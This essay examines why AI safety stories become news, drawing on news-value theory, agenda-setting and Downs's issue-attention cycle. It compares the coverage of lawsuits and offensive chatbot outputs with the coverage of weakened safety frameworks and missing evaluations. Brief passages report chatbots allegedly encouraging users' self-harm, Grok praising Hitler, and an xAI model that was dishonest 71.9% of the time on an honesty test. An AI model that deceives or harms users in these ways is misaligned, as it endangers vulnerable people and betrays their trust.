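# News Values, Agenda-Setting and the Issue-Attention Cycle in AI Safety Coverage

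## What counts as AI safety news

AI safety news is journalism about the harm that artificial intelligence does or could do, and about how the companies that build it try or fail to prevent that harm. It covers events ranging from a chatbot's offensive reply to a clause deleted from a company policy. Journalism scholars have long studied why some events become stories, how long those stories last and how coverage affects the priorities of readers and governments, and they now apply the same methods to AI. People who follow AI safety often claim that screenshots, victims and scandals crowd out drier coverage of what companies have promised and which tests they have run. Judging that claim requires knowing what the companies publish.

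### What developers publish

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

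Most frameworks rest on "if-then commitments", a term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts. The developer names a capability threshold, such as a model being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and then tests whether a model has reached it. If one has, the developer must add safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or stricter limits on what users can get out of it. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared also gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

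It is unclear how firmly the frameworks bind companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. That also makes it hard for reporters to show that a company has broken a promise.

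A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the safety report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It gives the model's test results, while the developer's promises are in the framework. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of such reports, describes OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as unusually complete, with attacks by outside testers, biological risk assessments, cybersecurity tests and checks for deception. In a sample of 100 cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time.

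Things can go wrong with both kinds of document. A document change is an edit to a safety framework, usage policy or similar text that adds, weakens or removes a commitment. An evaluation gap is a safety test that a developer promised, or that outsiders had reason to expect, but that the developer did not run, finish or publish. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for something else, the distance between a model's results in tests and its behaviour in real use.)

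### Five types of event

Most of what people call AI safety events fall into five types.

- A visible bad output is something a model produced that anyone can show in a screenshot. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Adolf Hitler on the social network X.
- A harmed person is someone whose injury or death others attribute to an AI system. Plaintiffs in a growing number of wrongful-death suits allege that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety.
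- A scandal inside a company is a conflict or misconduct among the people who run it or work there. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.
- A document change, as defined above: in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outran safety research, as Semafor reported. The new text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).
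- An evaluation gap, also as above: Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, and Fortune (2025) found the card still missing in April 2025. Google said that it had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming".

The Google example shows that outsiders can establish little about an evaluation gap, because they cannot distinguish a test that nobody ran from one that nobody published.

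The types overlap, and a few events fit none of them. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher lists this case for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, along with xAI's defence that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. A test result existed and the framework had not changed, but xAI released the model anyway. For a study of news, such breaches most resemble evaluation gaps, because an outsider finds both by comparing a company's results with its promises.

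### The claim and its two halves

The claim about AI safety coverage is that bad outputs, harmed people and scandals dominate it, and that document changes and evaluation gaps rarely become stories. Either part could be true without the other.

The claim that victims and scandals dominate is open to doubt, because much AI news is about business. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media that found nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Straight Arrow's 2026 article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* makes a similar complaint, that company announcements, platform algorithms and newsroom speed shape coverage more than independent checking does. If that is right, victims and scandals cannot dominate AI news as a whole. They might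 still dominate the smaller part that deals with safety, which is the fairer reading of the claim, but testing this means first deciding which stories count as safety news.

Several headlines count against the statement about rarity. In April 2025, a day after OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported on a missing system card in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A year later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. These stories refute "never" but not "rarely", because a handful of headlines doesn't show how many similar events went unreported.

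Four ideas from the study of news explain why the claim might be true and what would follow if it were. A news value, or news factor, is a property of an event that makes journalists more likely to report it, such as suddenness or harm to a person. A lawsuit over a death has more of these properties than a reworded paragraph does.

In agenda-setting, the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people or governments think it is. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) takes the idea from work Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published in 1972 and applies it to which AI risks the public treats as pressing.

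A frame is the angle of a story, meaning which causes, people and remedies it emphasizes and which it leaves out. OpenAI and Fortune framed the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differently. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus and "stronger requirements", whereas Fortune emphasized the risks OpenAI would now be willing to take.

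The issue-attention cycle is the economist Anthony Downs's five-stage account of how public interest in a problem jumps, peaks and fades while the problem stays largely unsolved. If it applies to AI safety, the number of stories in one month may be a poor guide to the number in the next.

### What an archive cannot show

Collecting news articles and sorting them by type can test the statement about dominance but not the one about rarity, because the number of articles about a type of event equals the number of such events, times the share that reached the news, times the average number of articles per reported event.

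Suppose that in one year 20 scandals take place and companies make 400 document changes. Reporters cover every scandal but only 20 of the document changes, and each event they cover draws five articles. A search of the archive will find 100 articles on scandals and 100 on document changes, so the two look equally newsworthy, because the 380 unreported changes don't appear. Article counts can show which kinds of event dominate coverage, but working out how rarely each kind is reported also requires a count of events from a source other than the press.

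An outside record supplies that number. It lists events independently of news coverage, so it can show what the press left out. A good record of document changes now exists. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequence. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

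Zhu then asked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Eight revisions came with an account that Zhu could test, and they contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. For 64% of these changes, readers could not tell from the account which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general area is counted as enough. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%).

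Language models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, no second person coded independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether a mention was vague or clear. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the direction of the result. A more important limitation for this report is that Zhu compared frameworks with company announcements and did not look at newspapers. The study provides a list of events, but someone still has to search a news archive to see which ones were covered. It does suggest one way a change could go unreported, because a reporter who works from the company's announcement will miss whatever it omits.

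The list also leaves unclear what counts as one event. Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 material changes by Zhu's count, and the end of the pause pledge was the one that made headlines. Another change removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards, which Anthropic's account of the revision did not identify. Version 3.0 was covered if each document is an event, but if each changed commitment is an event, most of the 86 surely went unreported. No sensible editor would run 86 stories, because a change is material if it alters a promise, and many altered promises interest very few people. A fair test has to choose the unit beforehand and say which changes deserved a story.

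Other records cover more kinds of text. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones, and violations of those policies. Since November 2025, Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policy texts from 12 generative AI services twice a day.

Evaluation gaps are harder to list because there is no earlier text to compare with the new one, so someone has to expect a document and notice that it is missing. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 covered the "Thinking" version but not the more capable "Pro" version. They were watching for this only because they had earlier spent $6,000 testing the wrong OpenAI model by mistake. After readers wrote in, they added a correction noting that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since o3-pro,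 that others had already remarked on this, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation. Whether OpenAI left a gap therefore depends on what one thinks a system card should cover, and any count of evaluation gaps will involve similar judgements.

The best-known lists of AI harms do not solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system led to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it plausibly could. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds both by searching news articles, so it cannot include an event that no outlet reported. Many of the sources in the AI Incident Database, another such list, are also newspaper articles, as Allaham and colleagues note. Definitions based on harm also fit a death or a dangerous reply much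 better than a deleted clause. The Future of Life Institute's index relies only partly on press reports, since its evidence also includes company documents and a survey.

### Why people argue about it

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, which have force only if somebody notices when a company breaks them. Gallagher objects that the companies write the rules and then judge their own performance against them. News coverage is one of the few outside pressures on companies to keep these promises. *Why Talk to Journalists*, an essay for people who work in AI safety, gives the example of stories about GPT-4o and "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that users develop or deepen in conversation with a chatbot. Those stories reached policymakers as well as OpenAI's investors and employees, all of whom can push the company to change its practices. If reporters rarely cover weakened promises,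 companies will face this kind of pressure mainly over harms people can already see, and they can loosen their plans for preventing worse ones with little opposition.

One reply is that developers now have to disclose some changes to their safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within thirty days and to justify the change. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Neither rule requires a company to list every commitment it has altered, as Zhu points out, so a regulator may receive the new text and still overlook the change. There is also more to read. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months after version 3.0,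 and both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a separate document for legal compliance, which OpenAI (2026) calls its Frontier Governance Framework.

A sceptic could reply that coverage may not achieve much. The press reported the end of Anthropic's pause pledge in February 2026, and in July the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to restore it. Scrutiny could even do harm by encouraging companies to promise less, since a company that breaks a definite promise risks a worse headline than one that never promised anything.

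## Theories of news values and tests against outside records

The most cited explanation of why some events become news comes from *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), a study of foreign reporting by two Norwegian peace researchers. They compared the world, where something is always happening to everyone, to an enormous set of radio stations all broadcasting at once. A listener who spins the dial quickly hears only a jumble, and has to stop at one station to understand anything. Galtung and Ruge worked out what would make a listener stop, then applied the answers to events.

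### The twelve factors

They used the metaphor to derive eight factors that they expected to hold in any culture. An event is more likely to become news if it has more of the following.

- Frequency: it unfolds in roughly the time between two issues of a newspaper or two broadcasts.
- Threshold: it is large enough, or grows suddenly enough, to register at all.
- Unambiguity: it has one clear meaning.
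- Meaningfulness: it happens in a culture close to the audience's own, or it affects the audience.
- Consonance: it fits what people expect or want to happen.
- Unexpectedness: among the events that people can make sense of, it is rare or surprising.
- Continuity: it belongs to a story that is already in the news.
- Composition: it balances the other items on the page or in the programme.

They added four factors that they thought mattered at least in Western countries: reference to elite nations, reference to elite people, reference to persons (the event looks like the work of particular individuals) and reference to something negative.

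Frequency, the least obvious of the twelve, is the time an event needs to happen and acquire a meaning. A murder fits between two issues of a daily paper. A dam takes years to build, so the papers ignore the construction and report the opening ceremony. If a soldier dies every minute during a battle, a daily reports the battle but not the individual deaths. Weeklies and yearbooks cover some of what dailies miss because they publish less often.

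Unambiguity is similar to simplicity, but a complicated event can still have a clear meaning. The theory holds that journalists are put off by events from which people could draw many inconsistent conclusions.

The news value "reference to persons" concerns who seems to have caused an event. News stories tend to read like sentences with a named subject, whereas a sociologist might explain the same event by social forces and name nobody. Galtung and Ruge gave five possible reasons for this and didn't choose among them. The first two are that Western culture holds people responsible for their own fates and that readers want someone to identify with. The third is that a person can act within a day, while a social structure can't be tied to a date. The fourth is that interest in the elite also favors stories about people. The fifth is that a story about a person needs only one interview and a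 photograph, while a story about a structure takes many interviews and a lot of data. Galtung (2020) later put the idea in terms of grammar, with the example of a corpse by the roadside, which is an important event but is unlikely to become news while nobody can say who did it.

Negativity follows largely from the other factors. Bad events fit the rhythm of the press better because they tend to happen faster. A fatal accident takes a moment, while bringing up a child takes years. People also agree more readily that a bad event is bad than that a good one is good. Bad news suits an anxious audience, and setbacks are more surprising in a culture that takes progress for granted. Galtung and Ruge called a negative event involving particular people a scandal. They thought scandals and three similar combinations of factors, such as conflict between great powers, so obviously filled the newspapers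 that nobody needed a content analysis to prove it.

The factors also affect how journalists report an event. Once they have selected it, they play up whatever made it newsworthy, which Galtung and Ruge called distortion. Everyone further along the chain, from the news agency to the editor to the reader, then selects and distorts again, which Galtung and Ruge called replication. They counted seven or eight steps between a foreign event and a Norwegian front page. After that many steps, a detail about a chief executive that took up one sentence of a court filing could easily have become the headline.

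### How the factors combine

If each of the 12 factors is scored as present or absent, every event has a score from 0 to 12. The additivity hypothesis is that a higher score makes an event more likely to become news. The complementarity hypothesis is that an event low on one factor has to be high on another to become news. The exclusion hypothesis is that an event low on all factors does not become news.

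If a newspaper accepted any event with at least six of the twelve factors, 924 different sets of six would qualify. Galtung and Ruge thought this variety might explain why readers don't notice the factors at work. The rule would also be rather permissive, since 2,510 of the 4,096 possible combinations have six or more factors.

Twelve factors form 66 pairs, so complementarity is easier to see with a single pair. Suppose that of 100 events, 25 are negative and involve a named person, 25 are only negative, 25 only involve a named person, and 25 have neither feature. A newspaper prints every event with at least one of the two features. All the printed stories without a named person are then negative, compared with half of those with one. A reader would conclude that impersonal events are more often negative than personal ones, although the two features are unrelated across all 100 events. Galtung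 and Ruge likewise predicted that the less personal a news story is, the more negative it has to be, as with earthquakes.

Galtung and Ruge tested a few of the pairs of factors on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. As they expected, people of lower rank appeared in more negative stories in 23 of 27 comparisons. The newspapers almost never quoted ordinary people, and only 2 of the 612 news items on Cyprus did. Galtung and Ruge also predicted that news from distant nations would be more negative, but they found no clear pattern. They admitted that they had no independent account of what had happened in the three countries, and concluded that they had hypothesised the factors but had not demonstrated them.

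### Scoring three AI events

To get a prediction about AI safety news from the theory, someone has to score the events. The table gives scores for three invented events at the same large American AI company, as an editor at an American daily might judge them. In the first, two parents sue the company, alleging that its chatbot encouraged their son's suicide. In the second, the company deletes its safety framework's commitment to let outsiders test each new model, and doesn't announce the deletion. In the third, the company promises to evaluate whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, releases the model and never publishes the evaluation. A question mark means that a reasonable scorer could give the opposite score.

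| Factor | Lawsuit over a death | Deleted commitment | Unpublished evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1: the parents file on one day | 1?: the edit has a date, but its effects may take years | 0?: nothing happens on any day, unless a deadline passes |
| Threshold | 1: someone died | 0?: no harm yet, though the commitment may guard against a disaster | 0?: no harm yet, though the danger may be great |
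| Unambiguity | 1?: the allegation is clear, the cause of death is in dispute | 0: it may be a retreat or mere tidying | 0: outsiders can't tell whether anyone ran the test |
| Meaningfulness | 1: many readers use chatbots | 1: many readers use the company's products | 1: many readers use the company's products |
| Consonance | 1?: it fits fears about children and technology | 1?: it fits distrust of large companies | 1?: it fits distrust of large companies |
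| Unexpectedness | 1?: rare, but less so with each new suit | 0?: companies often revise policies, though a reversal may surprise | 0: late reports are common |
| Continuity | 1: earlier suits made news | 0: no running story | 0: no running story |
| Composition | 0: depends on the rest of the page | 0: depends on the rest of the page | 0: depends on the rest of the page |
| Elite nations | 1: United States | 1: United States | 1: United States |
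| Elite people | 0?: an unknown family, but a famous company | 0?: a powerful company, but no leader appears | 0?: a powerful company, but no leader appears |
| Persons | 1: the son and his parents | 0: nobody signs the edit | 0: nobody visibly does anything |
| Negativity | 1: a death | 1?: a safeguard disappears, unless it was useless | 0?: the result might have been reassuring |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 3 |
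| Lowest and highest defensible total | 7 to 11 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 7 |

The lawsuit meets a threshold of six however one settles the doubtful scores. The deleted commitment scores five, one short, but other scorers could reach a different total. Someone who treats a famous company as an elite person and thinks the outside tests might have prevented a disaster would give it seven. A stricter scorer, who thinks the edit has no meaning until the company releases a dangerous model, would give it four.

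The deletion involves no deaths, but its score can rise if people become involved. If the chief executive defends the deletion in an interview, the event gains an elite person and a named individual and reaches seven. If a little-known safety researcher resigns over it, the event gains a named individual and reaches six. Conflict is not one of the twelve factors, so it helps indirectly, by bringing in people and making it plain that someone considers the change bad. The scores therefore predict that a document change will usually need a named person, a conflict or a powerful actor before it becomes news, which real cases can test. An unpublished evaluation needs three more factors to reach six. A senator's letter demanding the results would add a date, a powerful person and a named individual.

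The totals give every factor the same weight, which is surely wrong. An editor may care more about one death than about any four of the other factors combined. The threshold of six was also only an illustration. The exercise supports the order of the three events fairly well, with the lawsuit well ahead, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular deletion will get into the paper.

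### Newer lists

In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill, who had both worked as journalists, looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 lead stories from the news pages of the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph in March 1999. They found unambiguity and elite people most often, each in 46% of the stories. Negativity appeared in 36%, reference to persons in 33%, and threshold in only 14%.

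They warned readers not to trust these figures too far, because almost every factor involved guesswork. A story may look unambiguous because the event was clear or because the reporter wrote it clearly. The papers, for example, wrote about NATO's bombing of Serbia as though its meaning were obvious. Bad news for employers may be good news for their staff. The category of elite people included both the President of the United States and the Spice Girls. Many stories did not report an event, and were there to entertain readers or promote the newspaper's own campaigns.

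Harcup and O'Neill therefore proposed ten news values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's own agenda. They left out frequency and unambiguity, arguing that journalists can supply both. A reporter can pick one moment out of a long process and write a clear opening about an ambiguous subject. Document changes look weak on both criteria, but a reporter who understands a safety framework can pick out the one deleted sentence and explain what the company may now do that it previously promised not to.

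Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, repeated the exercise with their own list of news values on 711 lead stories from ten British papers in November 2014. Bad news was the most common value, found in 62% of the stories, followed by surprise in 49%. The power elite, meaning powerful people and organisations, featured in 30%. They also examined 25 of the year's most shared news stories on Facebook and Twitter. Entertainment featured in 17 of those and the power elite in only three, though the most shared stories may not resemble the ones people ordinarily share.

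This second study expanded the list to fifteen. It added exclusivity, conflict, audio-visuals (striking pictures, video or sound) and shareability (the likelihood that people will pass a story on) as separate news values. Harcup and O'Neill also separated drama from entertainment and added large corporations to the definition of the power elite.

The additions suit some AI events very well. An offensive chatbot reply can be shown in a screenshot, and people who find it funny or infuriating will share it. A lawsuit over a death involves conflict and bad news, and the definition of drama specifically includes court cases. The deleted commitment also fits better than before. It satisfies one of the fifteen values because it concerns a powerful corporation, and it has exclusivity as well if a reporter finds the deletion first. Harcup and O'Neill say that a story must generally satisfy one value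 and preferably more, so a document change at a leading developer qualifies even without a named person or conflict, though either would improve its chances.

But the same is true of nearly everything a large company does, so a list that covers all of it is little help in predicting which few things will be reported.

### What the newspapers left out

Harcup and O'Neill acknowledged that published stories could not show them what editors had left out. Rosengren had raised a fuller version of this objection decades earlier, in 1974. He argued in *International News* that Galtung and Ruge had built their theory in a way that might make it impossible to disprove as a whole, even if researchers could test parts of it.

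The additivity and complementarity hypotheses are hard to refute because most outcomes can be made to fit them. A high-scoring event that gets into the paper supports additivity, and an event that gets in with a few strong factors and several weak ones supports complementarity. If a high-scoring event stays out, a bigger event that day might explain its absence. A published story with hardly any factors would be the strongest evidence against the hypotheses, but a scorer who looks for another factor can usually find one.

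Rosengren objected in particular to tests of additivity and complementarity that used no data from outside the media. In the example of the 100 events, the newspaper's selection produced the link between impersonal and negative stories. But the same link could appear in a newspaper that printed every event, if impersonal events such as earthquakes and floods really are worse on average. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a record that includes the unprinted events. Galtung answered this objection and the charge of untestability in a rejoinder. Rosengren's own tests used parliamentary elections, which take place whether or not a foreign newspaper mentions them. He concluded from the results that the largely psychological theory needed to be part of a wider economic and political one.

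Raymond Smith used a different outside record, comparing the New York Times's reporting on China and India with diplomatic papers from the dispute between the two countries. A study of AI safety documents would need a similar design, since it would also compare newspaper coverage with official texts. Governments write diplomatic papers for their own purposes, so a list of events drawn from them is already selective, and a study of AI safety documents would have the same weakness.

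### Disasters on American television

Natural disasters allow a better test because researchers record them whether or not American television covered them. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, taken from an international database. The database generally included a disaster if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Eisensee and Strömberg then searched summaries of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN for the country and type of disaster. The networks had covered about one disaster in ten.

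| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one death in a volcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |

The last column gives the number of deaths at which a disaster of each type would have the same estimated chance of coverage as an eruption that killed one person. The estimates come from a statistical model that holds constant the country, the year, the month and the number of people affected. The figures are so large partly because ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points. The figure for food shortages is the least reliable, because the sample contained only 38 of them and the networks covered about one (3%).

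Even so, the frequency factor predicts the gap between sudden and slow disasters. An earthquake happens in a minute, while a drought may last for years. Droughts killed far more people per disaster than earthquakes did in this sample, so severity can't explain why the networks preferred earthquakes.

The study probably exaggerates the gap. Eisensee and Strömberg counted a story only if it aired between two days before and forty days after the disaster's recorded date, which would exclude a report on a drought in its sixth month. Earthquakes and volcanoes also provide dramatic pictures, so some of the preference may be for images rather than speed.

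*Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) found a similar pattern in newspapers and websites worldwide. Fetzer and Garg matched 3,769 disasters with 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries, and measured how much more often foreign outlets mentioned a country in the three days after a disaster struck it. Mentions rose by 7.4% after an earthquake, by 2.9% after a technological accident such as a transport crash, and by 1.3% after a storm. They found no reliable rise after droughts, extreme temperatures or floods.

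A three-day window is poorly suited to measuring coverage of droughts, which develop slowly, and widening it to a week on either side would not help much. Many floods are sudden and easy to film, but floods still drew no reliable increase in coverage, so suddenness alone doesn't get a disaster into the foreign news.

Both studies use the kind of outside data that Rosengren had asked for, and both support complementarity, in that deaths can make up for distance. Eisensee and Strömberg found that, after controlling for the type of disaster, a disaster in Africa needed about 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage on American television. According to Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about the same increase in German coverage as one that kills 43 in Italy. The death counts in both studies come from outside the press,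 although Eisensee and Strömberg lacked them for more than a quarter of their disasters. These counts let researchers compare near and distant disasters that killed similar numbers of people, so the pattern is unlikely to arise just because distant disasters are deadlier.

Chance also plays a large part in which disasters get covered. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a pupil shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine High School massacre. The networks covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, on a quieter day, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Eisensee and Strömberg found that other news displaced disaster coverage across the whole sample. The Olympic Games reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by about five percentage points, and there is no reason to think disasters are milder during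 the Olympics.

They also found that disasters during the Olympics were about six percentage points less likely to receive American government relief. They estimated that, among disasters the networks covered only because there was little other news, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, although the margin of error was wide.

A disaster was about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had just reported one of the same type on another continent. This fits Galtung and Ruge's continuity factor better than the idea that viewers and editors tire of a subject. It suggests that a second deleted commitment might get coverage more easily than the first, provided that the first made the news.

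News values explain fairly little about how a single country covers a single disaster. A disaster's type, death toll and duration accounted for about 12% of the variation in Fetzer and Garg's estimates, and adding the ties between countries raised that to about 19%. News values can describe a strong tendency across thousands of events and still predict the coverage of any one event poorly.

The comparison with AI is also limited because every disaster in these studies had already harmed or threatened people, and researchers could use deaths to compare an earthquake with a drought. A deleted commitment is slow to show its effects, as a drought is, but it has usually harmed nobody on the day it disappears, and there is no agreed measure of how much danger it adds. This makes heavy coverage even less likely than for a drought, though the disaster studies don't show by how much.

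### Newsworthiness in the telling

So far, this section has treated news factors as properties of events. In *Delving into the Discourse*, the linguists Caple and Bednarek (2013) call this the "material" view and distinguish it from two others. On the "cognitive" view, news values are journalists' beliefs about what their audience will find newsworthy. On the "discursive" view, which Caple and Bednarek have developed in their own research, journalists and press officers construct newsworthiness through words and pictures. They also discuss a related idea from the German researcher Joachim Friedrich Staab, who suggested that a journalist can ascribe a news factor to a story by stressing one aspect of the event.

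The deleted commitment shows how much room reporters have for this. One might write that the company has updated its safety framework, while another might write that its chief executive has broken a promise to let outsiders check for dangers, and add the executive's photograph and a comment from an angry former employee. Both versions could be accurate, but the second has a named person, a conflict and a powerful actor because the reporter sought them out.

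This makes it hard to test the prediction that document changes need such things to become news. Suppose researchers collect published articles about document changes and find an executive's name in nearly all of them. The name may be why an editor ran the story, or the editor may have wanted the story for another reason and the reporter added the name because news articles normally have one. Researchers can't tell which from the articles alone, so a theory tested only on them would seem to succeed every time.

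Reporters can add only so much news value to an event by how they tell it. In a story about a deleted commitment, for example, a reporter can quote a critic but can't honestly include a victim if there isn't one. In the disaster studies, the number of deaths and the type of disaster predicted coverage, and the researchers took both from a database that television reporters hadn't compiled.

A fair test would therefore rate each event before looking at its coverage. Scorers could start with Zhu's list of changed commitments and rate each change from the documents alone. At least two people would have to score each one, since the deleted commitment above could get anything from 2 to 8. They would then search a news archive. The results would support the prediction if changes already involving an executive or a public dispute reached the press much more often than equally serious changes without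 either, and would count against it if they did not.

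## Downs's issue-attention cycle and its tests on other issues

News factors help explain which events become stories, but not why people lose interest in unsolved problems. Anthony Downs tried to explain this in *Up and Down with Ecology: The "Issue-Attention Cycle"* (1972), written when Americans had suddenly begun to worry about pollution. He observed that their attitudes had changed much faster than the environment had, and concluded that public alarm about a domestic problem depends less on changes in the problem than on a cycle of rising interest followed by boredom.

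### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and a few experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people pay no attention. Downs thought conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public discovers them, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. In his account, people usually notice a problem after something dramatic happens, and a slow-moving problem can pass its worst point before then.

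Downs called the next stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A series of dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, makes people aware of the problem. They are alarmed but confident that the country can fix it soon. Downs attributed this optimism to the pressure voters put on politicians to claim that they can solve every problem, and to Americans' tendency to think that the obstacles to progress lie outside the structure of their society. If that were true, enough effort would solve any problem without anyone having to give up much.

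People then gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups, because the arrangements that cause the problem often benefit millions of people. Cars cause traffic jams and smog, for example, but their owners want to keep driving. New technology sometimes removes the harm without any sacrifice, and Americans at first expect it to do so for nearly every problem. Downs thought technology seldom works this way for the most pressing social problems, in which one group usually exploits another or keeps something for itself.

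Interest declines as more people realise how much they would have to give up. Some are discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most people feel some mixture of the three. By then the public has usually discovered another problem, which attracts more attention because it is new.

In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm may outlast the alarm. The Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty, still existed after poverty had faded as a central public issue. Parts of an old issue can also return by becoming attached to a newer one. Downs therefore expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention, on average, than problems the public had not yet discovered.

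### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs thought that the problems most likely to go through the cycle have three characteristics, at least to some degree.

- Most people do not suffer from the problem nearly as much as a minority does, usually less than 15% of the population.
- The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. American motorists and the highway lobby, for instance, benefited from a ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport.
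- The problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting. Riots held people's attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes fell sharply once the footage stopped.

Suicides that families blame on chatbots fit the first two conditions fairly well, since few users come to such harm and many others like the product. The third condition is less clear, because each new lawsuit brings another person's story. A weakened safety framework fits less well, because it may not have hurt anybody yet, and if it did contribute to a catastrophe, the victims might not be a minority. Downs was writing about harms that were already happening, so his conditions are little help with a risk of future harm.

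The conditions could also make the theory too easy to defend. If an issue stays in the news for ten years, a defender can say that it must have been exciting, or that too many people suffered from it. Downs wrote both that the cycle affects "most key domestic problems" and that not all major social problems go through it. Anyone testing the theory has to decide which issues qualify before looking at how long they stayed in the news.

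### Fifty years of American agencies

Downs based the cycle on impressions rather than counts. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for it in the organisation of the American federal government. They reasoned that a budget can grow without anyone paying attention to it, while creating or abolishing an agency takes an explicit decision. They used the government's official manual to code 2,071 changes between March 1933 and July 1982 as initiations (new organisations), successions (one organisation replacing another) or terminations.

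They grouped the changes by decade and by policy area, using fifteen areas and a category for the rest. Nearly every area had a clear peak, but at different times: public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. The peak decade's share of an area's changes ranged from 29% for natural resources to 67% for the environment.

Finding a peak is weak evidence for a cycle, because one of five decades will almost always have the most changes. The last "decade" in the data also runs from 1970 to the middle of 1982, a quarter of the whole period. Even at a steady rate of reorganisation, about 25% of the changes in natural resources would have fallen in those years, so a peak of 29% is very little evidence of a cycle. The figure for the environment is more convincing, although it rests on only 33 changes.

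Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's claim that attention stays above its starting level. They could not test it for areas that peaked in the first or last decade, because those areas lacked either an earlier or a later decade for comparison. For five other areas, they reported that activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it.

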